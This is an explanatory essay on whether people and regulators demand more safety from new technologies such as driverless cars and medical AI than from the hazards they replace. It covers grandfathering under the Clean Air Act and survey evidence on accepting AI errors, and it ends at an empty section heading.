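# Old Hazards, New Technologies and How Much Harm to Accept from AI

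## What does it mean to ask more of a new technology than of an old one?

People and governments often tolerate the harm a familiar technology does but require a new one to be much safer, or to have much stronger evidence of its safety, before it may replace the old one. Road traffic is the usual example. Crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. That was down from 39,254 in 2024, and the rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles was the second lowest on record. Humans did nearly all of the driving, and the states still license them to drive.

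Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), a body of state road safety offices, thinks driverless cars get a cooler reception. GHSA's statement *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) discusses a study that found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. In it, Adkins complained that "we" had for years expected such cars "to be flawless". He cited no survey or rule to show that the public demands this, so the remark is evidence only of how one road safety official sees the public.

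AI systems are entering driving, medicine and other work in which people already make mistakes that hurt others. How much harm to accept from these systems depends partly on whether the harm people already cause counts as a benchmark. Arguments about this quickly become confused unless a few words keep a fixed meaning.

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a car, a chemical or a faulty diagnosis. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Lawyers and economists often multiply the two, as *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (Gillette and Krier, 1990) does. In an example from *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2007), a precaution lowers the chance of a $500,000 loss from 10% to 8%, which reduces the expected harm by $10,000, from $50,000 to $40,000. Britain's Health and Safety Executive was warier of using a single number. Its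 report *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) says that risk always has at least two components, the probability and the event, because multiplying them can give the same result for frequent small accidents as for one very rare disaster.

An incumbent hazard is a source of harm already in use when a new technology arrives or when lawmakers write a rule. Human driving is the incumbent hazard for driverless cars, as coal once was for nuclear power. Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule, so that the rule applies only to newcomers.

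People tolerate a risk when they put up with it for the sake of a benefit, whether or not they think it is low enough. HSE distinguished this from accepting a risk, which means being willing to take it pretty well as it is. People who only tolerate a risk still want someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible. Road death is a tolerated risk. When HSE wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying in British traffic, and hardly anyone stayed off the roads because of it, but governments kept spending money to reduce the number.

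### Four forms of the asymmetry

The asymmetry is the practice of asking for more safety, or more proof of safety, from a new technology than from the one it could replace. The word can mean at least four different things, and people who argue about new technology often shift between them.

One way to ask more of a new technology is to exempt old ones from new rules. Hsu (2006) recounts that when Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, it imposed new pollution-control requirements but exempted existing facilities. Two identical factories could then face different rules because they were built at different times.

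A regulator can also set a numerical risk limit for everyone and a stricter one for newcomers. HSE set the maximum tolerable risk to any member of the public from a large industrial plant at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For new nuclear power stations it adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000, which it said a new station could broadly achieve. It described the risk from the about 35 reactors then running in Britain as one that "exists and is accepted", subject to continuing review of the oldest type. A proposed station that exposed a neighbour to a 1 in 50,000 risk would therefore have failed the benchmark for new stations, even though that risk was a fifth of the general limit. The British stations differ from the general case in being both new and nuclear, so a Dutch example gives a clearer comparison. An undated table, Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from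 various organisations*, lists a limit of 1 in a million for new facilities in the Netherlands and 1 in 100,000 for existing ones.

A new technology can face a heavier burden of proof than an old one even when both are held to the same limit on harm. In the United States, the maker of a new food additive has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the additive is safe, but natural foods that people have eaten for generations can be sold without such proof. Peter Huber (1983) collected this and many other examples in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*.

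People can tolerate less harm from a new technology than from an old one even when no rule requires the new one to be safer. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, described to 259 Chinese participants a crash in which a vehicle swerves to avoid another that has suddenly changed lanes, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. Some participants read that a person was driving and others that the vehicle was fully automated. On a ten-point scale they gave the human driver 5.24 for blame and the machine 6.73, although they felt no worse about the machine's crash (7.38 against 7.43 for negative feeling). Blame is only a rough sign of what people will tolerate, and the question about the machine covered both the driving system and its manufacturer, so some of the extra blame may be directed at the company. Chu and colleagues leave open whether the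 harsher judgement is a prejudice or a reasonable demand on an advanced technology.

The differences matter because they call for different remedies. A legislature can repeal an exemption, change a numerical standard or shift the burden of proof, but it cannot instruct people to blame a machine less.

### Peter Huber's old-new division

The burden of proof is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because the rule on paper may look the same for everyone. It was central to what Huber, an engineer and lawyer then clerking at the US Supreme Court, called the "old-new division" in American regulation. He observed that federal agencies control risk by one of two procedures.

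Under standard-setting, a business can operate as it likes until an agency tells it to do better. The agency has to start the process, pay for the evidence and defend the result in court, where judges will throw out a standard that rests on inadequate science. Under screening, which amounts to pre-market approval, the business must get permission first. It files the application, pays for the tests, and loses if the tests are inconclusive. Huber argued that Congress mostly uses standard-setting for old risks and screening for new ones. American regulators set standards for cars and coal burning but screened aircraft and nuclear plants. The pattern was imperfect because some statutes, including the Clean Air Act, mix the two procedures.

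A 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, shows how much the procedure matters. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace standards, had been moving towards a policy that would require employers to prove that any exposure to a substance that caused cancer in animals was safe. In effect, as Huber tells it, OSHA was trying to turn itself into a screening agency. The Court rejected this approach and required OSHA to show that its benzene standard would reduce a "significant risk". No court would have required the FDA to show such a risk before turning down a new food additive. The FDA could simply have said that it did not know whether the additive was safe.

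Suppose both kinds of agency apply the same limit, say a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year. The evidence on an old product and a new one is patchy, and the true risk of either could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The new product's maker cannot show that it falls below the limit, so the screening agency rejects it, but the old product stays on sale because the standard-setting agency cannot show that it exceeds the limit.

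| What the evidence shows | New product, under screening | Old product, under standard-setting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk below the limit | Goes on sale | Stays on sale |
| Risk could be above or below the limit | Stays out | Stays on sale |
| Risk above the limit | Stays out | Faces restrictions |

The two columns differ only in the middle row, where evidence is missing. How often products fall in that row depends on who has a reason to produce evidence. Huber points out that if the tests for a pesticide licence cost $20 million and the maker expects to earn $19 million from the product, the maker will never apply, even if the pesticide is perfectly safe. Delay also hurts the applicant, whose patent is running out, but it helps the owner of an old product, who pays nothing for compliance until the agency acts. The owner of a hazardous old product therefore has little to gain from finding out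 how dangerous it is.

The limits often differ in practice too. Huber noted that statutes calling for standards usually restrain the costs an agency may impose, while screening statutes rarely do. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld an OSHA standard for cotton dust even though the agency estimated that 15% of textile workers would still develop byssinosis, a lung disease, under it. A stricter standard would have threatened the industry, so it did not count as "feasible". A screening agency would be very unlikely to license a new fibre that posed the same risk to workers.

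Huber attributed the division to a belief in Congress that keeping out a unit of new risk costs less than cleaning up a unit of old risk. He was more skeptical of the idea that old risks are better understood, and pointed out that much about asbestos and wood fires was still unknown. He was writing as an advocate, and wanted agencies to compare each new product with whatever it would replace. Thirty-six years later, in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (2019), a different author, Bruce Huber, found the distinction between new and existing still built into much American environmental regulation.

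The pattern has a large exception, because regulators screen a new technology only if a statute already requires it. Otherwise they treat it like an old one, and the agency has to gather the evidence. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, used this to explain why American agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or autonomous vehicles. Agencies postponed making rules while they waited for information, and by the time they could justify acting, the young industries had grown large enough to resist. Driverless cars fit awkwardly into Huber's division because they are new, but American federal law regulates cars by setting standards rather than by screening them. The public can therefore want perfection from a driverless car before the federal regulator has written a rule for it.

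### Two kinds of regulatory error

A regulator that has to decide before the evidence is complete can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a product that does more harm than good, or block one that would have done more good than harm. Asking the applicant for more proof makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common, unless the applicant provides that proof.

Wrongly approving a product is no worse in principle than wrongly refusing one. Gillette and Krier describe the usual economic aim as keeping down the sum of the cost of risk and the cost of avoiding it, and the second includes forgone benefits. Suppose a new product has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 90% chance of saving 500. Approval brings 100 expected deaths and 450 expected lives saved, so on this count alone the regulator should approve it. The regulator may still hesitate, because if approval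 goes wrong, the 1,000 deaths will be linked to the product. If refusal is the mistake, 500 people will die of whatever the product would have prevented, as others did the year before, and no record will connect their deaths to the decision.

The same holds on the road. When a driverless car kills someone, there is a victim, a vehicle and a company to sue. If a safer driverless car would have prevented some of the 36,640 deaths of 2025, nobody could identify which ones, and the families would have no reason to think of a car that was never on the street. Huber saw this as the political root of the division. People who depend on an old product know who they are and will fight a rule that takes it away, but consumers who lose from a blocked product "don't know it". His examples include patients who waited years for drugs that other countries had already licensed. He also describes the FDA's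 ban on plastic bottles made of acrylonitrile, small amounts of which leached into the drink. The alternative was glass, and by his account exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year, but the FDA had no legal power to compare the two risks.

How much weight the hidden victims deserve depends on how often regulators block something better. Huber thought this happened constantly, because he believed new technologies were "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". He supported that belief with striking cases but no systematic count. Gillette and Krier, who class him among the technological optimists, leave open whether newer products are still less risky when risk includes more than death and illness.

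The victims of a wrongful approval are not always easy to see either. When a car crashes or a bottle bursts, the cause of the injury is clear, but radiation and many chemicals do their damage slowly. Radiation workers' risk of a fatal cancer peaks some 10 to 20 years after their exposure ends, according to HSE, and it shows up only as a somewhat higher number of cancers in the whole group. A product that did harm this way could stay on the market for decades without any patient being able to prove what caused their illness. Huber's argument about visibility is therefore strongest for hazards that kill immediately and visibly, as cars do.

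## Do people demand more safety from new technologies, and from AI, than from what they replace?

Huber blamed the old-new division on a belief in Congress, but Congress may only have been following the voters. Some researchers infer what the public wants from the risks people already take, and others ask people directly. Either way, a study can show that people demand more safety from a new technology only if it covers both that technology and the one it would replace. A patient who wants a diagnostic program to make fewer mistakes than doctors do today may be holding the program to a higher standard than doctors. But the patient may also want doctors to make fewer mistakes, and so may be holding both to the same standard.

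### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

The engineer Chauncey Starr (1969), in *Social benefit versus technological risk*, assumed that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and risk through trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should show how much risk the public will accept for a given benefit. He estimated the chance of death and the value of the benefit for activities such as car travel, aviation and electric power, and plotted one against the other. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from things they do voluntarily, such as skiing, as from things imposed on them, such as food preservatives, and that the risk they accept rises with the cube of the benefit, so they accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

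Under Starr's method, a new technology is acceptable at the same risk as an old one if it brings the same benefit and people have the same choice about exposure. The method therefore assumes that people hold old and new technologies to the same standard, so it cannot test whether they do.

Starr's numbers have not held up well either. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to his data and found that accepted risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and roughly the sixth power for involuntary ones. Because the curves rise at such different rates, they cross, and no single ratio, such as 1,000, separates them. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had placed one of them (natural hazards) arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. The other benefits were also hard to measure. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000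 per American by estimating how much national output depended on it, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the output of the utility industry.

More fundamentally, accident records don't show what people knew or what else they could have chosen. Starr noted that car travel had spread as it became safer, and took the level where the death rate settled to be the risk society judged acceptable. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income had grown about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could finally afford to. People may also put up with risks they don't approve of. A commuter with no bus, for example, may drive every day and still think the roads far too dangerous.

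### Asking people directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants first rated either the risks or the benefits of each item. They then said whether its present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and, if it was not acceptable, by what factor it should change. The instructions described an acceptable risk as one where further safety would not be worth the sacrifices it required, which discouraged people from asking for zero risk.

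In 1978, half of the judgements called for an activity to be safer and only 40% called its risk acceptable, so these people did not think society had already found the right balance. By 2013 the share calling for more safety had fallen to 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is probably because many of the risks had become smaller, although the 1978 Oregon group, which was liberal and environmentally minded, may also have had higher standards.

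The 2013 participants wanted cars, a familiar hazard, to be 5 to 8 times safer, depending on whether they rated benefits or risks first, but wanted nuclear power to be only about 2.5 times safer. Because they also rated nuclear power as riskier than cars to begin with, their answers implied that they would accept two to four times as much risk from nuclear power as from cars. If people demanded more safety from new technologies than from old ones, we would expect the opposite. These multiples are erratic, though. The same participants wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer, yet found handguns, which they rated the most dangerous item on the list, more or less acceptable as they were.

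Participants also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as how voluntary, deadly, controllable and new its risk was. The ratings tend to move together in two groups, which *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) calls dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people fear it at a gut level, feel unable to control it and think it could kill many at once. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, slow to show its effects and poorly understood.

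Newness is one of the traits that make a risk seem unknown, but dread seems to have more influence on what people want done about it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want its risk reduced and strict regulation imposed. Experts' judgements of risk mostly follow expected annual deaths. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later cancers from it, but it damaged the whole American nuclear industry.

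The evidence that newness matters by itself is weaker. In the 1978 data, how new an item seemed had almost no correlation with how risky it seemed (0.05). In 2013, newer items seemed riskier once Fox-Glassman and Weber controlled for the other eight characteristics, but that result could easily change because there were only 30 items and many correlated ratings. For each point an item gained on the unknown scale, the level of risk participants found acceptable fell by about 13%, but so did the level they perceived, so they were not asking for a proportionally larger reduction.

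The list is poorly suited to testing for an effect of newness. Participants rated no item newer than nuclear power, which scored 3.7, close to the middle, on a seven-point scale from new to old. No one compared a technology with the specific thing it would replace, either.

### Self-driving cars

Liu, Wang and Vincent did make that comparison in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Interviewers approached people in public places such as parks, bus stations and shopping centres, and got usable answers from 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China. All of them read statistics on road deaths, then about half judged the risks of human driving and the rest judged the risks of a future in which self-driving cars provided daily transport. They saw a range of risks, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, and rated each as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to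 accept or fully acceptable. Liu and colleagues counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each level of risk.

For fatal crashes in South Korea, the curves were:

- Human driving: share accepting = −0.121 × ln(risk) − 0.891
- Self-driving: share accepting = −0.096 × ln(risk) − 0.752

Setting the share to one half gives the level of risk that half of the participants would accept. The table compares this level with the actual risk to people in each country.

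| Yearly risk of death | Actual road risk | Half accept from human driving | Half accept from self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 450,000 |
| China | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 2 million |

Self-driving cars would have to be 4.6 times as safe as human-driven ones for half of the South Koreans surveyed to accept them, and 4.3 times as safe for half of the Chinese. Liu and colleagues summarise their results for fatal crashes by saying that people want self-driving cars to be 4 to 5 times as safe. The average safety ratio people wanted was lower for injuries (4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China) and for crashes that only damaged property (3.5 in both countries).

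The safety multiple makes the disagreement look larger than it is. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the Korean curves put acceptance at 50% for human driving and 35% for self-driving. Self-driving cars must be 4.6 times as safe to close that 15-point gap because acceptance rises by only about 22 percentage points for every tenfold reduction in their risk. The multiple also depends on what share of people must accept the risk, ranging in South Korea from 3.0 at 30% acceptance to 8.7 at 80%.

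The participants did not approve of the existing risk from human driving either. Half of the Koreans accepted only about an eighth of the actual risk, and half of the Chinese accepted about a ninetieth. But Liu and colleagues counted "hard to accept" as a refusal, and a risk that people find hard to accept but live with is very close to what HSE meant by a tolerated one. The answers therefore don't show that people refuse to tolerate the roads as they are. The participants also didn't have to give up a car or agree to a lower speed limit to get the safety they asked for.

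In two further experiments, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students to imagine taking a taxi. Some read that the taxi had a human driver and others that it drove itself, but in both cases it was described as being as safe as the average human driver. On a ten-point scale, the Chinese students rated the acceptability of the risk at 5.44 for the human driver and 4.71 for the self-driving car. The Korean students rated it at 4.57 for the human driver and 4.01 for the self-driving car. In a statistical analysis, lower trust in the self-driving car helped explain the difference in acceptability, but greater fear of it did not. Fear did help explain why the Korean students were less willing to ride in it.

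Another 120 Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risk about as readily as the earlier group had accepted the human driver's, with scores of 4.61 and 4.62. This is consistent with the figure of 4 to 5 times as safe but doesn't establish it, because nobody was asked about a taxi two or three times as safe.

The finding about trust has another possible explanation. Someone who trusts a self-driving car less than a human driver with the same stated record may not believe the car's record. They could be holding both to the same safety limit but adding a margin for their doubt about the car. They would then want more proof rather than more safety, and better evidence could satisfy them without any change to the car.

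In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) examined how much of this demand has to do with machines, using a nationally representative American sample of 1,745 people. They asked about half of them how safe a ride-sharing company's self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% of this group would ride in one that avoided 10% of the accidents an average driver has.

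The other half of the sample answered the same question about a human driver whose safety the company had measured. At this lowest level, even fewer than 11% would ride with the human, so the 11% alone doesn't show that people demand more from machines. The self-driving car attracted significantly fewer riders than the human only when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. Shariff and colleagues suspect that a small group of enthusiasts explains the reversal at the lowest level. In their second survey, of 896 people, 19 would ride in a self-driving car even if it was among the least safe 1% of drivers, and only one would ride with a human that unsafe.

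Their third survey, of 1,925 online workers, gives the clearest measure of the difference. On average, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of American drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. The median driver is safer than 50%, so people wanted self-driving cars to be 29 points above the median. They wanted 18 of those points from human drivers too, and the other 11 only from self-driving cars. This split is rough because percentiles do not convert neatly into crash rates, but it suggests that much of the apparent asymmetry is a wish for any driver, human or machine, to be better than average.

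People may want a better-than-average driver because they believe they already are one. In the second survey, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, although only half of drivers can be safer than the median. The safer people rated themselves, the more safety they demanded from both human and machine drivers. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found the same inflated self-ratings in an online sample of American drivers. Most of them wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one or allow one on public roads. Those who rated themselves well above average were therefore setting a standard for public roads that, by their own estimate, most licensed drivers would fail.

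It is less certain that people demand more safety from self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. In the third survey, Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that most people wrongly think themselves better than average. This lowered their self-ratings from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then asked less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed. Overconfidence may therefore explain the standard people set for a stranger's driving better than the one they set for a machine's. The correction also widened the gap between the two standards, so the extra safety demanded only of machines was somewhat less than 11 points among participants who had not been told about the bias.

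Promises of safety could explain some of the rest. Shariff and colleagues point to experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) on harm from products that people buy for protection. Participants awarded larger punitive damages when a smoke alarm caused a fire than when a refrigerator did. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, though the second was safer overall. Companies have promoted self-driving cars as life-saving, so people may judge them the way they judge the smoke alarm. If so, a new technology sold mainly for convenience should meet less of this resistance.

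Few if any of these respondents had ridden in a self-driving car. Attitudes can also change quickly. The American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between those dates, an Uber test car in Arizona became the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. Surveys from around that time may not reflect the views of people who have since seen driverless taxis on their own streets.

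### Medical AI

Doctors and patients also tend to hold AI to a higher standard than people, though few studies have asked them about both. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a poll at a Copenhagen hospital, where a newly introduced program for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis had misclassified a patient. The poll was taken at a morning meeting of the radiology department in February 2022. For reports on knee osteoarthritis, staff accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from radiologists and radiographers and 6.8% from AI.

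The same staff answered both questions, so a general wish for fewer mistakes cannot explain the difference. But this was an informal poll of one department, including its secretaries, and the answers varied widely. Lenskjold and colleagues analysed 44 responses after excluding an outlier, a person who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would change the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, so staff would still accept more errors from humans, but by a smaller margin.

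Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, had a much better sample. In 2025 they posted questionnaires to 500 physicians and 500 other adults, chosen at random from across Sweden, and 45% and 31% replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task it stated how well humans perform and asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or to refer unnecessarily. These were the answers for chest pain:

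| | True emergencies referred, out of 100 | Unnecessary referrals, out of 100 patients who did not need one |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's present performance | 84 | 66 |
| Physicians' minimum for AI | 95 | 50 |
| General public's minimum for AI | 100 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted the AI to beat the human benchmark in the other two tasks. The public wanted it to miss no emergencies and also raise fewer false alarms. Meeting the first demand alone is easy, as Rasmus Arvidsson remarks in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, because an AI that says everyone is sick will never miss a serious disease. But no trial of ordinary size could prove that an AI misses no emergencies, since an AI that caught all 100 emergencies in a trial might still miss up to about 3% in the long run.

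The Swedish figures cannot establish a double standard, because respondents said how many emergencies an AI should be allowed to miss but not how many a nurse should. They were told that the nurse misses 16 in 100. Perhaps they would have set the same limit for the nurse, as people in 1978 also wanted most existing hazards to be safer. Arvidsson and colleagues did find little support for an AI that merely equals present practice, though the low response rates add some doubt, particularly for the public.

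Surveys of specialists leave the same gap. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered ophthalmologists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists, 64% wanted AI used for screening to perform better than the average specialist. For AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis, 80% did. That figure may be higher because specialists gain little from advice no better than their own opinion, rather than because they distrust new technology. Views also differ between professions. In *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, 24% of German surgeons would accept screening AI that only equals the average experienced specialist. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30% of Australian dermatologists said that an AI's error rate must match that of the best dermatologist.

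Interviews give a better idea of why people judge machines more harshly. The Swedish women interviewed in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* thought a missed cancer would be devastating either way, but were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI. They reasoned that people make mistakes but hospital technology should work, and they saw little point in introducing AI that didn't. Two added that a flaw in an AI could repeat across many patients, while a radiologist having a bad day would miss only a few cancers. That concern could justify holding an AI to a stricter standard even if its average error rate were the same as a radiologist's.

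### When people accept AI readily

Other patients care much less about whether a human or an AI makes the decision. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye disease that often needs repeated treatment ranked ways of deciding whether to treat them again. The options varied in error rate, the speed of the report, whether a human or an AI read the tests, and whether the result was checked. Error rate and checking mattered most. Whether a human or an AI read the tests mattered little, and whether the checker was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

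This method makes people trade one feature against another, so it may be closer to a real choice than asking for a maximum error rate. People who can name any limit have no reason to name a high one. In the macular study, a patient who rejected an accurate AI might have had to accept a less accurate human instead. Some patients wrote that AI should not be used at all, but the rankings as a whole did not reflect that view.

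People's acceptance of AI may depend on whether a human checks its work. *Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics* found that 94% of patients surveyed would endorse a program that could tell moles from melanoma well, if it assisted their doctor. Only 41% would also consider using it as a stand-alone system in the doctor's practice, while 38% would not. Patients were asked about the same, equally new technology in both cases.

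Psychologists have found a similar split in how people treat advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that people who see an algorithm make even small mistakes often abandon it for a human forecaster who does worse. They called this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, especially on objective tasks, and called this algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be true, because a person may start out with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly after an error. That would also fit the Swedish women's view that technology should simply work. Dietvorst and colleagues (2016) later found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly.

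People's behaviour is the largest piece of contrary evidence. OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. They did not wait for proof that chatbots were safe, or were wrong less often than a library, a search engine or a knowledgeable friend. Some use them where mistakes can do harm. Arvidsson and colleagues cite surveys in which 17% of Americans used general-purpose AI tools for health questions at least monthly, and a quarter of British general practitioners reported using such tools in 2025, up from a fifth a year earlier.

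Otway and Cohen's objection to Starr applies here too. The number of users shows what people put up with, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they think acceptable or whether they know the risks. Many users can also check an answer, ignore it or ask again, which a passenger in a driverless car cannot do. Still, the figures rule out any general claim that people refuse a new technology until it has proved safer than the old one. They also suggest that the demand for near-perfection in surveys does not reliably predict what people will do once a product is cheap, useful and available.

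The same people can hold both attitudes. According to the University of Gothenburg, just over seven in ten of the Swedish physicians had tried chat-based AI tools, but few used them to make clinical decisions. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, surveyed online participants in four English-speaking countries. Of the 170 who answered about both settings, 24% called accuracy "extremely important" in the AI tools they used for work, and 9% said the same of those they used in private. Participants rated how much accuracy mattered to them, not how many errors they would accept, and the question did not mention human work. Still, the answers suggest that people adjust their standards for AI to how serious a mistake would be.

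People therefore do demand more safety from new technologies than from what they replace, but only under some conditions. They do so when they imagine a machine taking over a task in which a mistake could injure them and they could not step in, as in a driverless taxi. Even then, much of the extra demand disappears when researchers ask the same question about a human. It also weakens or disappears when a person checks the result, when people have to weigh accuracy against other things they want, or when they can try the technology themselves and disregard its mistakes. Newness may add to the demand, but no study here separates its effect from those of distrust, dread and loss of control, which can all persist after a technology is no longer new.

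## How do laws exempt existing hazards, and what follows?

Legal exemptions for existing hazards can outlast the legislators who wrote them. When the US Congress passed new safety rules for power plants, chemicals and medical devices, it exempted those already in use. The European Union has since done something similar for AI systems.

The exemptions differ in how they end. Bruce Huber distinguishes full exemptions, which last as long as the product does, from partial ones. Someone who buys a lawnmower in the United States has a full exemption and can run it until it breaks, however strict the emission rules for later mowers become. A partial exemption may end on a fixed date or when a triggering event occurs, such as rebuilding a plant. Owners can postpone a fixed date only by lobbying for a later one, but they often control whether a triggering event occurs.

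### Power plants under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited large new coal boilers' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain, to 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. Owners could meet this limit by burning low-sulphur coal. The 1977 amendments created New Source Review, a permit programme that also required large new boilers to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise release. In practice they needed a scrubber, which strips the gas from the exhaust. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, cite official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run.

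Existing plants were exempt from these federal requirements, although states could still regulate them. Defenders of the exemption argued that it costs more to fit controls to an old plant than to build them into a new one, and that owners who had invested under the old rules deserved protection. Shavell has since argued that such exemptions can be efficient. There was also a political reason for the exemption. Stavins (2005) notes in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that existing firms may welcome strict rules for new plants because the rules keep out competitors.

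Many in Congress also thought the exemption would soon stop mattering. Senator Howard Baker expected most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old to close within 5 to 20 years. But according to Bialek and colleagues, more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

A plant lost its exemption if it made a major modification that increased its emissions, but routine maintenance did not count. Owners therefore had a reason to describe large projects as repairs. Bialek and colleagues describe a court case against Duke Energy. By the late 1980s, some of Duke's exempt plants had deteriorated so much that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, spending several times what the entire generating units had originally cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did little to enforce the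 modification rule until 1999, when it began a series of cases against electricity companies.

The trigger could also discourage improvements that would reduce pollution. As Stavins explains, an upgrade that lets a plant produce more electricity from the same fuel makes it cheaper to run, so the plant may run longer and emit more over a year. The upgrade could then end the exemption even if the plant displaced dirtier plants and total emissions in the region fell.

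Congress never repealed the exemption from New Source Review, but later laws reduced its value. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants as a group and made both old and new plants hold a tradable allowance for each ton they emitted. Existing plants received many of their allowances free, but their owners could sell spare ones, so even the owners of old plants now had a reason to pollute less.

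### The Gruenspecht effect

In the early 1980s the economist Howard Gruenspecht showed that a stricter rule for new products can raise total pollution for a time, because it encourages people to keep the old ones. He studied cars, but an invented example about power plants illustrates the mechanism.

A region has 20 old coal plants, each of which emits 100 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. The yearly cost of running an old plant rises by $2 million each year. Its owner replaces it when that cost reaches $40 million, the yearly cost of a new plant including construction. Two plants reach that point every year. Technology has improved, so a new plant emits only 40 tons even if no rule requires it to.

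The government now limits new plants to 20 tons, and the extra equipment raises the yearly cost of a new plant to $50 million. The old plants are exempt. Each owner will therefore wait until an old plant costs $50 million a year to run, which takes another five years.

| Years after the rule | Total emissions without the rule | Total emissions with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 tons | 2,000 tons |
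| 5 | 1,400 tons | 2,000 tons |
| 10 | 800 tons | 1,200 tons |
| 15 | 800 tons | 400 tons |
| 25 | 800 tons | 400 tons |

For the first 12 years, the region's air is dirtier than it would have been without the rule. Emissions are lower from year 13 on, but the reductions don't make up for the earlier extra pollution until year 25. If the old plants had also had to meet the 20-ton limit, emissions would have dropped to 400 tons as soon as their owners fitted the equipment.

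The example depends on new plants being cleaner even without the rule. If an unregulated new plant emitted 100 tons like the old ones, replacing old plants would not reduce pollution, so delaying their replacement would do no harm. Stavins adds that the delay matters most for long-lasting equipment, such as power plants and buildings, because the temporary increase in emissions can last for decades.

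### How large the effect has been

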